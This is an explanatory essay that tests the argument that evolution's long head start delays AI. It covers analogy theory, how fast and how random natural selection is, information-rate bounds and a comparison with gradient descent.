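# Evolution as a slow, random optimiser, and what comparisons between evolved biology and AI can show

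## The head-start objection and the ideas needed to judge it

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when inherited differences affect how many offspring individuals leave. Over more than three billion years it has produced eyes, wings, immune systems and the human brain, without a designer or a plan. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do some of what brains do, such as perceive, learn, reason and act. Both processes produce systems that solve problems, so people often use evolution to argue about the future of AI. Some think it suggests that engineers can build intelligent machines, since an unguided process produced intelligence. Others expect machines to trail people for a long time, since that process took so many years.

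The pessimistic version is the head-start objection, which holds that AI cannot soon match humans because evolution has worked on human abilities for billions of years. In its strongest form, the argument is that every person descends from an unbroken line of organisms that survived long enough to reproduce. In each generation, hunger, predators, disease and rivals tested bodies and nervous systems, and the variants that did worse left fewer descendants. No laboratory has run tests that long or that realistic. A newborn starts life with the results, including a brain that will learn a language from a few years of ordinary talk. Engineers have worked on AI for less than a century, and nobody fully understands the brain they hope to match. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, a chapter on whether medicine could improve healthy people, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) raise a similar worry by asking anyone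 who proposes such an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?"

The number of years cannot carry the objection alone. Every living species is equally evolved, as Kevin Kelly points out in The Technium, so bacteria have the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind them as people do. If elapsed time conferred intelligence, bacteria would have it. The head start must therefore lie in what selection did along the line of animals that led to humans. That makes it shorter than the slogan suggests, because nervous systems are less than a billion years old, a point that Shulman and Bostrom (2012) take up in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*

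### Three claims that the objection runs together

People who raise the objection may mean any of three things, and they often slide between them.

One claim is that evolved designs are too good to beat. Bostrom and Sandberg see some truth in this, since attempts to improve complex systems that nobody understands well often backfire. But they describe three kinds of case in which an engineer of modest ability can still do better.

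- The tradeoffs may have changed. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body mass and uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which was a heavy cost when food was scarce, and the width of the birth canal limited the size of a newborn's head. A computer faces neither limit.
- The goals may differ. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and people want other things. A mediocre technician who could never design a car can still turn a good one into a device for collecting rain.
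- Engineers may have tools and materials that evolution never had. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this answer, because evolution has often achieved with primitive means what modern technology cannot.

They were thinking of drugs and other changes to human bodies. Someone building a machine has more opportunities, because changing one part doesn't require keeping the rest of an organism alive.

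The search claim, by contrast, is that finding intelligence takes a search as large as evolution's. This could be true even if brains are full of flaws, because workable designs may be so rare that finding one takes an immense amount of trial and error. Shulman and Bostrom give the claim some support. They estimated the computing power needed to simulate the history of animal nervous systems neuron by neuron, and concluded that even another century of Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power, would not supply it. But the estimate counts against AI only if engineers have to repeat the search. Much of what evolution worked on, such as the chemistry that supplies cells with energy, is irrelevant to engineers, who can run computers on mains electricity.

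The inheritance claim is that humans are born with knowledge that machines lack. It concerns a learner's prior, meaning what the learner assumes or favours before it sees any data. A child may need few examples of a face or a falling object because ancestral experience has already shaped how the child's brain treats them. A machine without such a prior would have to learn the same things from data. Someone could accept this claim while rejecting the perfection claim and the search claim.

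The standard reply is that evolution is slow and random and cannot look ahead, so intelligent people with a plan should match its results much faster. People have already surpassed evolution in some areas: telescopes show things no eye can see, aircraft outpace every bird, and chess engines beat every human champion. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew the comparison with flight in the 1970s, arguing that birds, bats and insects had shown flight to be possible before people mastered it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued more generally in 2010 that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution can do that, people probably can too, before long.

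These examples bear on different claims. Telescopes bear on the perfection claim, but only for one function of one organ. Chess engines bear on it for a mental skill, although chess is far too recent for selection to have shaped anyone's ability to play it. Aircraft bear mainly on the search claim, because their designers did not have to repeat the search that produced wings. The remark that evolution is slow and random also bears on the search claim, because if the original search was wasteful, the problem is easier than the length of the search suggests. The examples barely address the inheritance claim, since telescopes do not learn and a chess engine can win without any information about faces, gravity or other people.

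### Where the "slow, random" description comes from

A wiki entry on the evolutionary argument for human-level AI, hosted by two online forums where people discuss AI risk, describes evolution as "extremely slow, random and erratic". Its editors compare evolution to a drunkard's walk, citing Leonard Mlodinow's 2008 book of that name, and to a "fickle, and tightly shackled tinkerer", citing Powell and Buchanan's *Breaking Evolution's Chains* (2011). Neither work is a study of how efficiently evolution searches for intelligence.

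Mlodinow's subject is chance in everyday life. The review in Science News, *The Drunkard’s Walk*, mentions gambling, sports and the shuffle function in Apple's iTunes, and presents the drunkard's unpredictable stumbling as a metaphor for how people move through life. In biology, the image is better known from *Full House*, a 1996 book by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, which *The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity* criticises. Gould argued that if lineages gain and lose complexity at random, and complexity has a minimum but no maximum, the most complex organisms will tend to become more complex over time even if nothing pushes life in that direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* accuses Gould of misrepresenting what other biologists believed about progress. Whoever is right, a random walk in complexity across the whole history of life does not imply that selection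 within a population is random, because a type that leaves more offspring than its rivals tends to spread.

Powell and Buchanan, writing about human genetics, compare deliberate changes to human genes with ordinary evolution, which they call unintentional genetic modification. They object that evolution works under constraints that severely limit how far it can serve what people rightly value, and that it destroys life on a vast scale in the process. An earlier version of the wiki entry kept more of this, quoting their description of evolution as a "morally blind" tinkerer. Later editors cut those two words, and a partly moral criticism came to read as a judgement about engineering.

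Allen Buchanan has made the same case elsewhere against people who picture an organism as the work of a "master engineer", and likes to quote Darwin on the "clumsy, wasteful, blundering, low and horridly cruel works of nature". An opponent of genetic enhancement replies in a New Atlantis blog post that Buchanan overstates the haphazardness. Molecular genetics has shown how much stays stable over very long periods, and new traits often come from small mutations that change how old, conserved genes interact. Although the post also draws a political conclusion that the biology does not require, its biological correction is fair. Mutation may be haphazard, but "erratic" is a poor word for selection, which preserves much of what already works.

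### Basic terms

An optimiser is a process that searches among possible designs and tends to keep those that score better on some measure. It needs no purpose or foresight. A baker might optimise a bread recipe by changing one quantity each week and keeping the change if more loaves sell. Natural selection is an optimiser in this sense, and its measure is fitness, the expected number of offspring a type leaves relative to others.

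A genome is an organism's complete set of DNA, the long molecule that parents copy and pass on. DNA is a sequence of four kinds of chemical unit that work like letters, and changing even one letter can affect the organism. Many adults of northern European descent can drink milk comfortably because of a one-letter change near the gene for lactase, the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar.

A neural network is a computer model made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after one more simple operation. The name comes from the model's loose inspiration in biology, but Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, an article for biologists, warns that AI systems are not yet anything like human brains.

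Take a network with a single unit that predicts a taxi fare from the distance in kilometres and the waiting time in minutes:

predicted fare = w₁ × distance + w₂ × waiting time

The numbers w₁ and w₂ are the weights, which training changes. Training leaves the architecture fixed, which here is one unit that takes two inputs, multiplies each by its weight and adds the results.

Gradient descent is the usual way to set the weights. Start with both at 1. For a ride of 3 kilometres with 1 minute of waiting, the network predicts a fare of 4 euros. The driver charged 8, so the error is 4 and the squared error 16. Calculus gives the slope of the squared error with respect to each weight, which is −24 for w₁ and −8 for w₂. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight would reduce the error, and raising w₁ would reduce it three times as fast. The rule is to subtract from each weight a small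 multiple of its slope:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 1.24 and 1.08. The prediction rises to 4.80 euros and the squared error falls to 10.24. After thousands of rides, the weights settle close to the taxi company's real prices. Large networks have many layers of units, and the same kind of calculation adjusts all their billions of weights together.

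Some systems involve two nested searches. The outer loop shapes a learner over many lifetimes or trials, and the inner loop is the learning within a single lifetime or training run. Newly hatched geese follow the first large moving thing they see and quickly learn to recognise it, usually their mother. The outer loop is the selection that built this disposition over many generations, and the inner loop is one gosling learning what its mother looks like. Engineers do something similar when they train a dozen networks with different architectures and keep the one that performs best.

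### What makes an argument from analogy good

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not those elements are alike. In an argument from analogy, we start from features that a source and a target are known to share, and infer that the target probably, or at least plausibly, also has some further feature of the source. In the head-start objection, the source is evolution and its products, and the target is AI.

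Counting similarities is not a sound way to judge such an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why, using an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

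In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in an analogy. Horizontal relations are similarities between the source and the target, such as the fact that Earth and Mars both orbit the sun. Vertical relations hold within the source or within the target, as when some condition on Earth helps to make life possible there. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. His argument relies on horizontal relations and has hardly any vertical ones, since he had little reason to think that those features make Earth habitable.

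Hesse required three things of a good scientific analogy. The source and target must share observable properties, those properties must be causally related to the feature being inferred, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that causal relation in the source. The causal requirement is the most useful, but it is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to metal points, only that they occurred together in laboratory electricity, but his argument was still good enough to justify an experiment.

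Paul Bartha's 2010 account keeps the core of Hesse's idea but loosens it. The arguer needs a "prior association", which is a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the inferred feature. The arguer also needs "potential for generalization", which is reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would break it.

To apply this test to two cars, suppose your neighbour's car burns six litres of fuel per hundred kilometres, and yours is the same model with the same engine. You can expect yours to burn roughly the same amount, because engine, weight and shape largely determine fuel consumption. If you tow a caravan every day, that is a critical difference and the inference fails. If the two cars instead share a colour, a dealer, a radio, a brand of floor mat and a year of registration, but have different engines, the argument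 is worthless even though the list of similarities is longer, because those similarities have little effect on fuel consumption.

A sound analogy may support only a weak conclusion. Darwin drew on the work of animal and plant breeders to argue for natural selection, but in an 1860 letter he claimed only that the analogy, together with what was known about the struggle for existence, made the hypothesis "in some very slight degree" probable. That was enough to make the hypothesis worth checking against many facts.

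Moravec's comparison with flight passes the test if the conclusion is only that machine intelligence is possible. Birds fly by the same physics that governs aircraft, so a flying animal is good evidence that a heavy machine could fly. Brains are similar evidence that machines could be intelligent, provided that thinking depends on what a brain does and not on some property that only living tissue has. To conclude that machine intelligence will come soon, we would need to show that the time evolution took reflects how hard intelligence is to find, rather than how evolution happened to search or what else selection was acting on. The inheritance claim requires that inherited knowledge is what lets people learn quickly and that AI systems have no equivalent.

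## How natural selection works: what is random in it and how slow it is

Biologists can partly separate how hard a design is to find from how well natural selection searches for it, because the basic process is simple enough to describe in a few equations. This search is very slow in large, slow-breeding animals.

### One generation, step by step

Imagine an island with food for 1,000 mice. Each year the adults breed and die, and 1,000 of their young grow up to replace them.

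Some differences between offspring and their parents come from mutation. Cells that copy DNA for an egg or a sperm get a few letters wrong. In mammals the error rate is roughly one letter in a hundred million per generation, so a human child, who inherits about six billion letters from its two parents, has around 60 new errors. Most have no noticeable effect, and among the rest, harmful ones far outnumber helpful ones.

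Recombination shuffles the DNA that the parents already have. A mouse carries two copies of each chromosome, and each egg or sperm receives a patchwork of the two. This can bring together two helpful mutations that arose in different mice, or separate a helpful mutation from a harmful one nearby.

The next step is differential reproduction, which is selection itself. Suppose one mouse has a new variant that makes its fur slightly warmer, and carriers leave 3 per cent more surviving young than other mice. *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (Park, Simon and Krug, 2009) describes the usual model of this step, the Wright-Fisher model. For each member of the new generation, the model picks a parent at random from the old one, and each parent's chance of being picked is proportional to its fitness. Real mice have two parents, but the model is close enough for following a single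 variant.

The draw also produces drift, which is change due to luck in who reproduces. Our warm-furred mouse has 1.03 young on average, but it may leave three or none. Under the model it has a 36 per cent chance of leaving none, against 37 per cent for a mouse without the variant, so in its first year the helpful variant is almost as likely to disappear as a useless one.

### What "random" means here

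Mutations are random in the sense that they do not arise because they would help. A run of cold winters doesn't make mutations for warmer fur more likely to occur. Some mutations are still much more likely than others. For example, DNA letters with certain chemical tags change unusually often. Recombination is random in roughly the same way as shuffling cards. Drift is chance variation in which gene variants get passed on, and its effect is larger in smaller populations.

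Selection is a steady bias in one direction. A casino's edge on a single spin of a roulette wheel is under 3 per cent, yet its yearly profit is quite predictable, even though no single spin is. In the same way, a 3 per cent advantage in offspring is too small to notice in one mouse's life but decisive over hundreds of generations, provided the variant survives the first few. Chance outweighs selection when a variant's advantage is well below one divided by the population size, which is about 0.1 per cent on the island.

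Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022) challenged the idea that mutations arise without regard to their effects. In *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, they argued that thale cress, a small weed, mutates less where mutations would do most damage. This is hard to test, because selection removes harmful mutations before anyone can count them. They started with 107 lines of plants that researchers had bred for 24 generations, growing each generation from a single, randomly chosen seed so that almost any mutation that did not kill or sterilise the plant would persist. After adding further lines, they reported 58 per cent fewer mutations inside genes than in nearby DNA, and 37 per cent fewer in essential genes, although their abstract puts the second figure at two-thirds. They proposed that chemical marks on the packaging of important genes attract the cell's repair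 machinery.

Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation*, put 4,322 of the reported mutations through a conventional filter, and only 160 passed. More than half of the rejected mutations were close to long runs of the letters A or T, where sequencing machines tend to misread a letter as a copy of its neighbours. When Wang and colleagues simulated two million such misreadings, they found almost the same dip in apparent mutations inside genes. In the more reliable data, essential genes did not have a lower mutation rate than other genes. The original team had also used evidence from wild plants, but Charlesworth and Jensen (2022), in *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana*, showed that ordinary selection against harmful mutations could explain that pattern.

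Monroe and colleagues published an *Author Correction* (2023) and a formal reply to Wang (2023). According to the review *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria*, they maintain that the finding holds despite the sequencing errors. That seems doubtful when so few of the mutations pass a standard filter. But even if they are right, thale cress would only have a general way of protecting its important genes. It would suffer fewer harmful mutations, but it would still have to wait for a mutation that helps in a drought to arise by chance.

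### How long one improvement takes

Let s be a variant's advantage, so that s = 0.01 means 1 per cent more offspring, and let p be the chance that a single new copy eventually reaches fixation, the point at which every member of the population has it. In a large population, a new copy fails only if every copy it leaves in the next generation also fails. Under the Wright-Fisher model this gives

1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

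and when s is small, the solution is close to p = 2s. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of fixation. In a population of a million, a useless mutation has a one-in-a-million chance, so the small advantage improves the odds 20,000 times. It still fails 49 times out of 50.

The time to fixation follows from the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, which grows by a factor of 1 + s in each generation. With N individuals, the ratio starts near 1/N and has to reach about N, when a single non-carrier is left. That is growth by a factor of N², so

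generations to fixation ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

where ln is the natural logarithm. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, uses both formulas to argue that evolution is a far weaker designer than its admirers think. For N of one million and s of 1 per cent, the second formula gives 2 × 13.8 / 0.01, or about 2,763 generations. At 25 years per human generation, that is 69,000 years for one modest improvement to spread.

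Waiting for the right mutation can take even longer. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million letters, a particular letter changes in somebody about once every hundred generations. If the mutation has a 2 per cent chance of spreading each time it occurs, it must occur fifty times on average before it spreads, which takes about 5,000 generations.

These figures describe one variant that starts from a single copy, has a constant advantage and spreads through a population of constant size. Animal breeders get results much faster, because a herd already contains many variants that affect milk yield or body size, and choosing the best parents changes how common all of them are at once. Natural selection can also act on many variants at once, so the slow spread of one variant is a poor guide to how fast a whole genome can improve.

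### Why selection cannot plan ahead

A variant spreads because of its present effect in combination with the genes that are already common. Yudkowsky describes a variant, B, that raises fitness by 5 per cent, but only in individuals that also carry variant A. While 1 per cent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of fixation is 0.1 per cent. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common, and A has to become common through some benefit of its own. A programmer can write code today because another part of the program will need it next week, but selection cannot favour a variant for its future use. A complex organ therefore has to evolve through a series of steps, each of which was beneficial, or at least did little harm, at the time.

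Because natural selection makes small changes to existing bodies, it can leave them with inefficient layouts, such as the route of the nerve that controls most of the muscles in a giraffe's voice box. This nerve, the recurrent laryngeal nerve, branches off the main nerve trunk in the chest. On the left side, it loops under the large artery by the heart and climbs back up the neck. The detour is several metres long in an adult giraffe, although the brain and the voice box are close together. In fish, the corresponding nerve runs fairly directly from the brain to the gills, passing behind an artery. As the descendants of fish evolved necks and their hearts moved down into the chest, the artery pulled the nerve down too. Each small increase in length did little harm. Moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would have required a change in how the embryo grows, and could not have happened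 through a series of slightly shorter routes.

A more direct route can work, and an engineer who noticed the detour in a drawing would switch to it. In fewer than one person in a hundred, the right-hand nerve runs straight to the voice box because the artery it normally loops around has developed in an unusual place. These people can usually speak normally. The arrangement has not spread, presumably because the shorter nerve brings too little benefit to matter and the misplaced artery sometimes presses on the gullet.

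Drift can carry a population by chance through a less fit arrangement to a better one, as De Vladar and Barton (2011) explain in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*. This gets much harder as the population grows or the intermediate stage becomes less fit, so drift helps with small obstacles more than with a major redesign.

### How much information selection can add

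Several researchers have looked beyond single variants and asked how many bits of information selection can add to a species in each generation. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. De Vladar and Barton describe selection as a transfer of information from the environment into DNA, which suggests that the transfer might have a maximum rate, as a telephone line does.

Robert Worden proposed a strict limit in 1995. If couples have C children on average, the long-run gain is at most about

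log₂(C/2) bits per generation

The limit is 1 bit if each couple has four children and 3 bits if each has sixteen. When only two of sixteen children survive to replace their parents, selection has picked one in eight, which takes three yes-or-no choices.

Worden's limit applies to information that shows up in observable traits. For example, a species in which everyone has blue eyes has one more bit of this information than a species split evenly between blue and brown. The limit covers the long-run average across all traits, and it excludes the recovery of lost traits, as might happen if the descendants of moles regained their sight. Worden claimed that the limit holds for both sexual and asexual species, but concedes in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), a postscript to the original paper, that the mathematics was not rigorous.

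The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. He imagined a genome of G letters, each either good or bad, and defined fitness as the number of good ones. The population doubles in every generation, and then the less fit half dies. If G is 10,000 and the letters are set at random, the average individual has 5,000 good letters, give or take about 50. The fitter half averages about 5,040, so one round of selection gains about 40 good letters. If parents copied themselves, the descendants of the best few individuals would soon take over and the variation would run out. Further gains would then depend on new mutations and slow to about 1 bit per generation. Recombination keeps producing new mixtures, some of them better than either parent, so the gains continue at a rate of order √G. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is about 10,000 bits per generation.

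In a postscript, Worden calls MacKay's assumption that fitness is a simple sum absurd. A protein's shape depends on its letters in combination, and a chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. In Worden's example, a new sense organ needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20 per cent. No individual will get all 40 bits by luck, so the organ has to evolve in stages, perhaps ten stages of 4 bits with a 2 per cent advantage each. Each stage takes about 130 generations to reach half the population, so the whole organ takes about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

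The objection to using a sum is fair for the parts of an organ that are useless without one another. It is weaker for the many genes that each change a trait slightly, because a product of many factors close to 1 behaves much like a sum. The sense-organ example is limited because it follows only one trait through ten successive stages. In a sexual population, hundreds of other traits can improve over the same 1,300 generations, and recombination can bring the improvements together. MacKay's model starts with too much variation, because every letter differs between individuals, while in real populations most letters are the same in nearly everyone.

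Other theoretical work mostly counts against a universal limit of about 1 bit per generation. De Vladar and Barton report that the old link between the cost of selection and the information gained holds very generally for asexual populations but fails with recombination. Yudkowsky claimed in a second essay, *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), that mammals can gain at most 1 bit per generation, but later added a note that a simulation had failed to match the claim.

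Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, then proved a more general bound. They measure information by comparing what evolves under selection with what would evolve from mutation and drift alone. If two letters would otherwise be equally likely and selection makes one of them certain, it has added 1 bit. If it only raises that letter's chance to 75 per cent, it has added 0.19 bits. In symbols, with φ for the probabilities without selection and ψ for those with it,

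information = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ)

Their bound is

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

where N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C here is the cost of selection, a measure of how unequal individuals are in fitness. Writing w for an individual's fitness relative to the average, C is the population average of w log₂ w. Suppose half of a population can expect 20 per cent more offspring than average and the other half 20 per cent fewer. Then C is about 0.03, and for 10,000 sexual individuals the bound is around 600 bits per generation.

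This limit differs from the older ones by the factor of N. To make a variant certain to fix in one generation, selection would have to stop every non-carrier from reproducing, which requires an enormous C and gains just 1 bit per unit of C. A weak advantage, acting in many individuals over many generations, only shifts the odds of an outcome that drift would otherwise decide, but it can gain up to N bits per unit of C. Hledík and colleagues explain that earlier authors, including Worden, got much stricter limits because their models left out chance.

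The proof covers several standard models of a population of constant size, and it allows for recombination and competing mutations. The limit also applies to observable traits, because selection cannot shape traits more precisely than it shapes the population's genes. But real populations may stay far below the limit. They come close only when selection on each letter of the genome is weak, and changes in the direction of selection can undo earlier gains. Some selection also goes into removing new errors, which adds nothing.

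### Since the split from chimpanzees

The human and chimpanzee lines separated roughly six to seven million years ago, or about 250,000 generations at 25 years each. The competing limits allow very different amounts of new information in that time.

| Whose limit | Bits per generation | Total on the human line |
|---|---|---|
| Worden, brain only | 0.1 | 25,000 |
| Worden, whole body, four children per couple | 1 | 250,000 |
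| MacKay, genome of 100 million bits | about 10,000 at first | 50 million, when every letter is good |
| Hledík and colleagues, 10,000 individuals, C = 0.03 | 600 | 150 million |

For the whole body, the highest figure is 600 times the lowest. The highest is almost certainly too high. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that human ancestors gained information at that pace for long, and the two species' genomes differ at only about 35 million single letters, mostly because of drift. Spreading variants interfere with each other when they lie close together on a chromosome, and this sets a tighter limit. *Limits to the rate of adaptive substitution in sexual populations* (2012) puts the maximum at about one helpful fixation every 200 generations per centimorgan, a unit of chromosome length based on how often recombination splits it. The human genome is about 3,500 centimorgans long, which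 allows 17 or 18 helpful fixations per generation. If each is worth 2 bits, the total since the split is at most about 9 million bits, and a population as small as that of early humans would probably not have produced enough helpful mutations to reach it.

Worden uses the strict limit to argue that at most a few per cent of the human brain's design can be new, because animal brains have been evolving for perhaps 100 million generations and the rapid growth of the human brain took only the last two million years. (The postscript equates two million years with 10,000 generations, which would make each generation 200 years long. At 25 years each, there would be 80,000 generations, and the conclusion still holds.) On this view, the human brain is mostly a larger version of an older design, and chimpanzees share nearly all of the supposed head start. The looser bound allows for much more that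 is specifically human, but it is not evidence that it exists. A count of bits also doesn't measure importance, since one small change that lets brain cells divide for longer in the womb could alter the whole brain.

### Why "dumb and slow" is too harsh

The examples so far have been large animals, which are the least favourable case for fast evolution. A flask of the gut bacterium *E. coli* can hold a billion cells that divide every half hour or so. At their usual rate of DNA copying errors, they produce around a million new mutations per generation. The *E. coli* genome allows about 14 million different one-letter changes, so most of them can arise in the flask within a day. By the formula above, a variant with a 5 per cent advantage would need about 830 generations to take over the flask, which is two to three weeks.

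Without recombination, adaptation speeds up much less than population size grows. Park and colleagues give experimental estimates for bacteria of between one helpful mutation per ten thousand cells and one per ten million in each generation. A billion cells would therefore produce at least a hundred at once, in different cells, whose descendants then compete. All but one of these families eventually die out, and their helpful mutations are lost with them. As a result, the speed of adaptation grows only with the logarithm of population size, so going from a million cells to a billion makes it about one and a half times as fast. Recombination prevents much of this loss. Neher, Shraiman and Fisher (2011) point out in *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations* that it allows helpful mutations that arise in different individuals to come together later.

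Bacteria also exchange genes directly, sometimes between distantly related species, which is one reason antibiotic resistance spreads so quickly. A bacterium that picks up a working resistance gene skips the search that produced it. Much of life shares useful genes, although Yudkowsky's complaint that snakes' venom is no help to foxes is mostly true of animals. Potter (2026), in *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition*, compares this to a simulation by the economist Brian Arthur, which started with simple logic gates and produced circuits that could add four-bit numbers by repeatedly combining parts that already worked.

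These strengths give little support to the head-start objection. Human ancestors bred slowly, had an effective population of perhaps 10,000, and could not acquire useful genes from distant species as bacteria do. They had recombination, but not the huge populations that make it most valuable.

Another strength of evolution, which does extend to our ancestors, is that selection tests whole organisms in the real world, against weather, parasites, rivals and the chemistry of their own cells, all at once. An engineer's simulation tests a design only against the hazards somebody thought to include, while selection also acts through hazards nobody has ever described. This is partly why living things cope so well with damage and surprise. Yudkowsky grants that nobody can yet build a self-replicating machine the size of a butterfly.

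A single animal's life gives selection little information about its genes. A mouse with a slightly better memory may starve in a bad winter, while one with a worse memory may leave ten young. The only feedback is the number of offspring, which doesn't show which of the mouse's thousands of genes helped or harmed it. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates a separate correction for every weight. Selection can only pick out one gene's effect by averaging over many lives, which is why small advantages take so many generations to spread.

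## Natural selection compared with gradient descent

Gradient descent can correct every weight separately because a neural network is a chain of simple operations, all of them known exactly. To make a prediction, the computer runs the input forward through the layers. To find how each weight affects the error, it works backwards from the error, a method called backpropagation. It calculates how the error would change if the last layer's outputs changed slightly, uses the answer to do the same for the layer before, and continues to the first layer. Because the calculation for each layer reuses the results from the layer after it, the backward pass takes only about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, however many weights there are. The computer can therefore find the effect of every weight with about as much arithmetic as it needs for three predictions.

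Without a backward pass, someone could estimate the gradient by nudging each weight in turn, rerunning the network and noting the change in error. For a billion weights, that takes a billion trials before the first step. Mutation needs fewer trials per step but gives less information, because it changes many things at random and each trial shows only whether the changes helped overall.

### How little one random change achieves

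Any change to the weights is a step in a space with one dimension per weight. A small step of a given length reduces the error most if it goes straight down the slope. If the step goes in a random direction instead, the reduction is proportional to the cosine of the angle between that direction and the best one. The cosine is 1 if the two directions coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

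In the taxi-fare network, the slopes were −24 for w₁ and −8 for w₂, so the best direction raises w₁ three times as fast as w₂. The squared cosine of the angle between the best direction and raising w₁ alone is 24²/(24² + 8²), or 0.9, and for raising w₂ alone it is 0.1. These add up to 1, as they would for any two perpendicular directions, by Pythagoras's theorem.

With n weights, there are n perpendicular directions, and their squared cosines also add up to 1. If we pick the whole set at random, no member has a better chance than another of lying close to the slope, so each has the same expected value:

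expected cos²θ = 1/n

With two weights, the squared cosine of the angle between a random direction and the slope averages a half, and guessing works quite well. With a billion weights, it averages a billionth. The typical cosine is then about 0.00003, so the random direction is within two thousandths of a degree of perpendicular to the slope.

Suppose the error surface is a perfectly round bowl, so that the error is proportional to the squared distance from the bottom. The steepest downhill direction points straight at the bottom, and one step of the right length gets there. The best possible step along a random direction removes a fraction cos²θ of the error, where θ is the angle between that direction and the steepest one. With n weights, this fraction averages 1/n. With a billion weights, halving the error would take about 700 million such steps, even if every one had the ideal length.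 Real error surfaces are not round bowls, and gradient descent takes many thousands of steps on them, but it avoids this additional slowdown from the number of weights.

Natural selection also has sparser feedback than gradient descent. Pretraining gives a language model an error for every word it tries to predict, while selection acts only on an organism's total performance across its experiences. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* (2013) emphasises this restriction.

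### When mutation and selection follow the gradient

Blind mutation can nevertheless follow the slope on average. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a very simple kind of evolution that involves one network and no population. In each round, the computer adds a random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and spread σ. If the error has not risen, it keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old weights. As σ shrinks towards zero, the average movement per round approaches

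average change = −(σ/√(2π)) × gradient / length of gradient

where the gradient is the list of all the slopes. This is gradient descent with steps of a fixed length, plus random jitter. In a second version, the computer sometimes accepts a harmful change, with a probability that falls as the harm grows. A number β sets how strict it is, and the average movement is then ordinary gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2.

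This works because every random change is as likely as its opposite. Sideways changes barely affect the error, so selection keeps them equally often in both directions and they cancel out over many rounds. Selection rejects uphill changes, so the downhill ones accumulate.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training networks to reproduce a sine curve. With 90 weights, the average of 1,000 evolutionary runs closely tracked gradient descent. With 7,489 weights in a network with eight hidden layers, the average of 100 runs was almost the same network that gradient descent produced. With larger mutations, the evolutionary runs no longer matched gradient descent, but the networks could still learn unless the mutations were very large.

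The equivalence applies to the direction of movement, but the methods still differ in efficiency. By the first formula, average progress is about 0.4σ per round, while each mutation has a length of about σ√n. In a network with a billion weights, each mutation is therefore about 79,000 times as long as the average progress per round.

Natural populations may not meet the conditions of the proof, which assumes tiny changes to every parameter at once and a fixed score that the computer can measure exactly. A typical mutation changes a single DNA letter and can disable a whole protein. Luck affects how many offspring an animal leaves, and the traits that favour reproduction change as parasites evolve and climates change. Organisms also compete and recombine their DNA, and Whitelam and colleagues point out that more complicated evolutionary schemes do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

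Natural selection probably resembles gradient descent more closely for traits that many genes each affect slightly, such as body size. In an equation that the biologist Russell Lande published in 1979, a population's average traits move towards higher fitness, but with a bias towards the combinations of traits with the most inherited variation. If the same genes lengthen arms and legs, selection for longer legs will lengthen the arms too. A population can therefore keep getting fitter while its traits change in a direction well away from the one that would raise fitness fastest.

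### Whether selection finds general solutions

A slow search can still find solutions that work in new situations. Frank (2026) argues in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* that natural selection does this for the same reason large neural networks do. His example is an animal whose brain could recognise either the exact outline of a rattlesnake or the features snakes have in common. Only the second would protect it from a kind of snake its ancestors never met.

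As a neural network grows, its error on new examples first falls and then rises, peaking when the network has just enough weights to fit the training data exactly. In much larger networks the error falls again. This pattern is called double descent, and it contradicts statisticians' earlier expectation that a model with too many adjustable numbers would memorise the accidents in its training data and do badly on anything new. One explanation is that a very large network can fit the same data in many ways, and simple, smooth solutions take up more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to reach one of them.

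Frank applies this to the networks in which genes switch one another on and off. The connections between genes correspond to weights, past environments to training data and new environments to test data. He predicts that yeast, whose gene regulation is more complex, will have more general solutions than bacteria, and that multicellular organisms will have more general ones still. He also predicts that older gene circuits will cope better with new conditions than recent ones.

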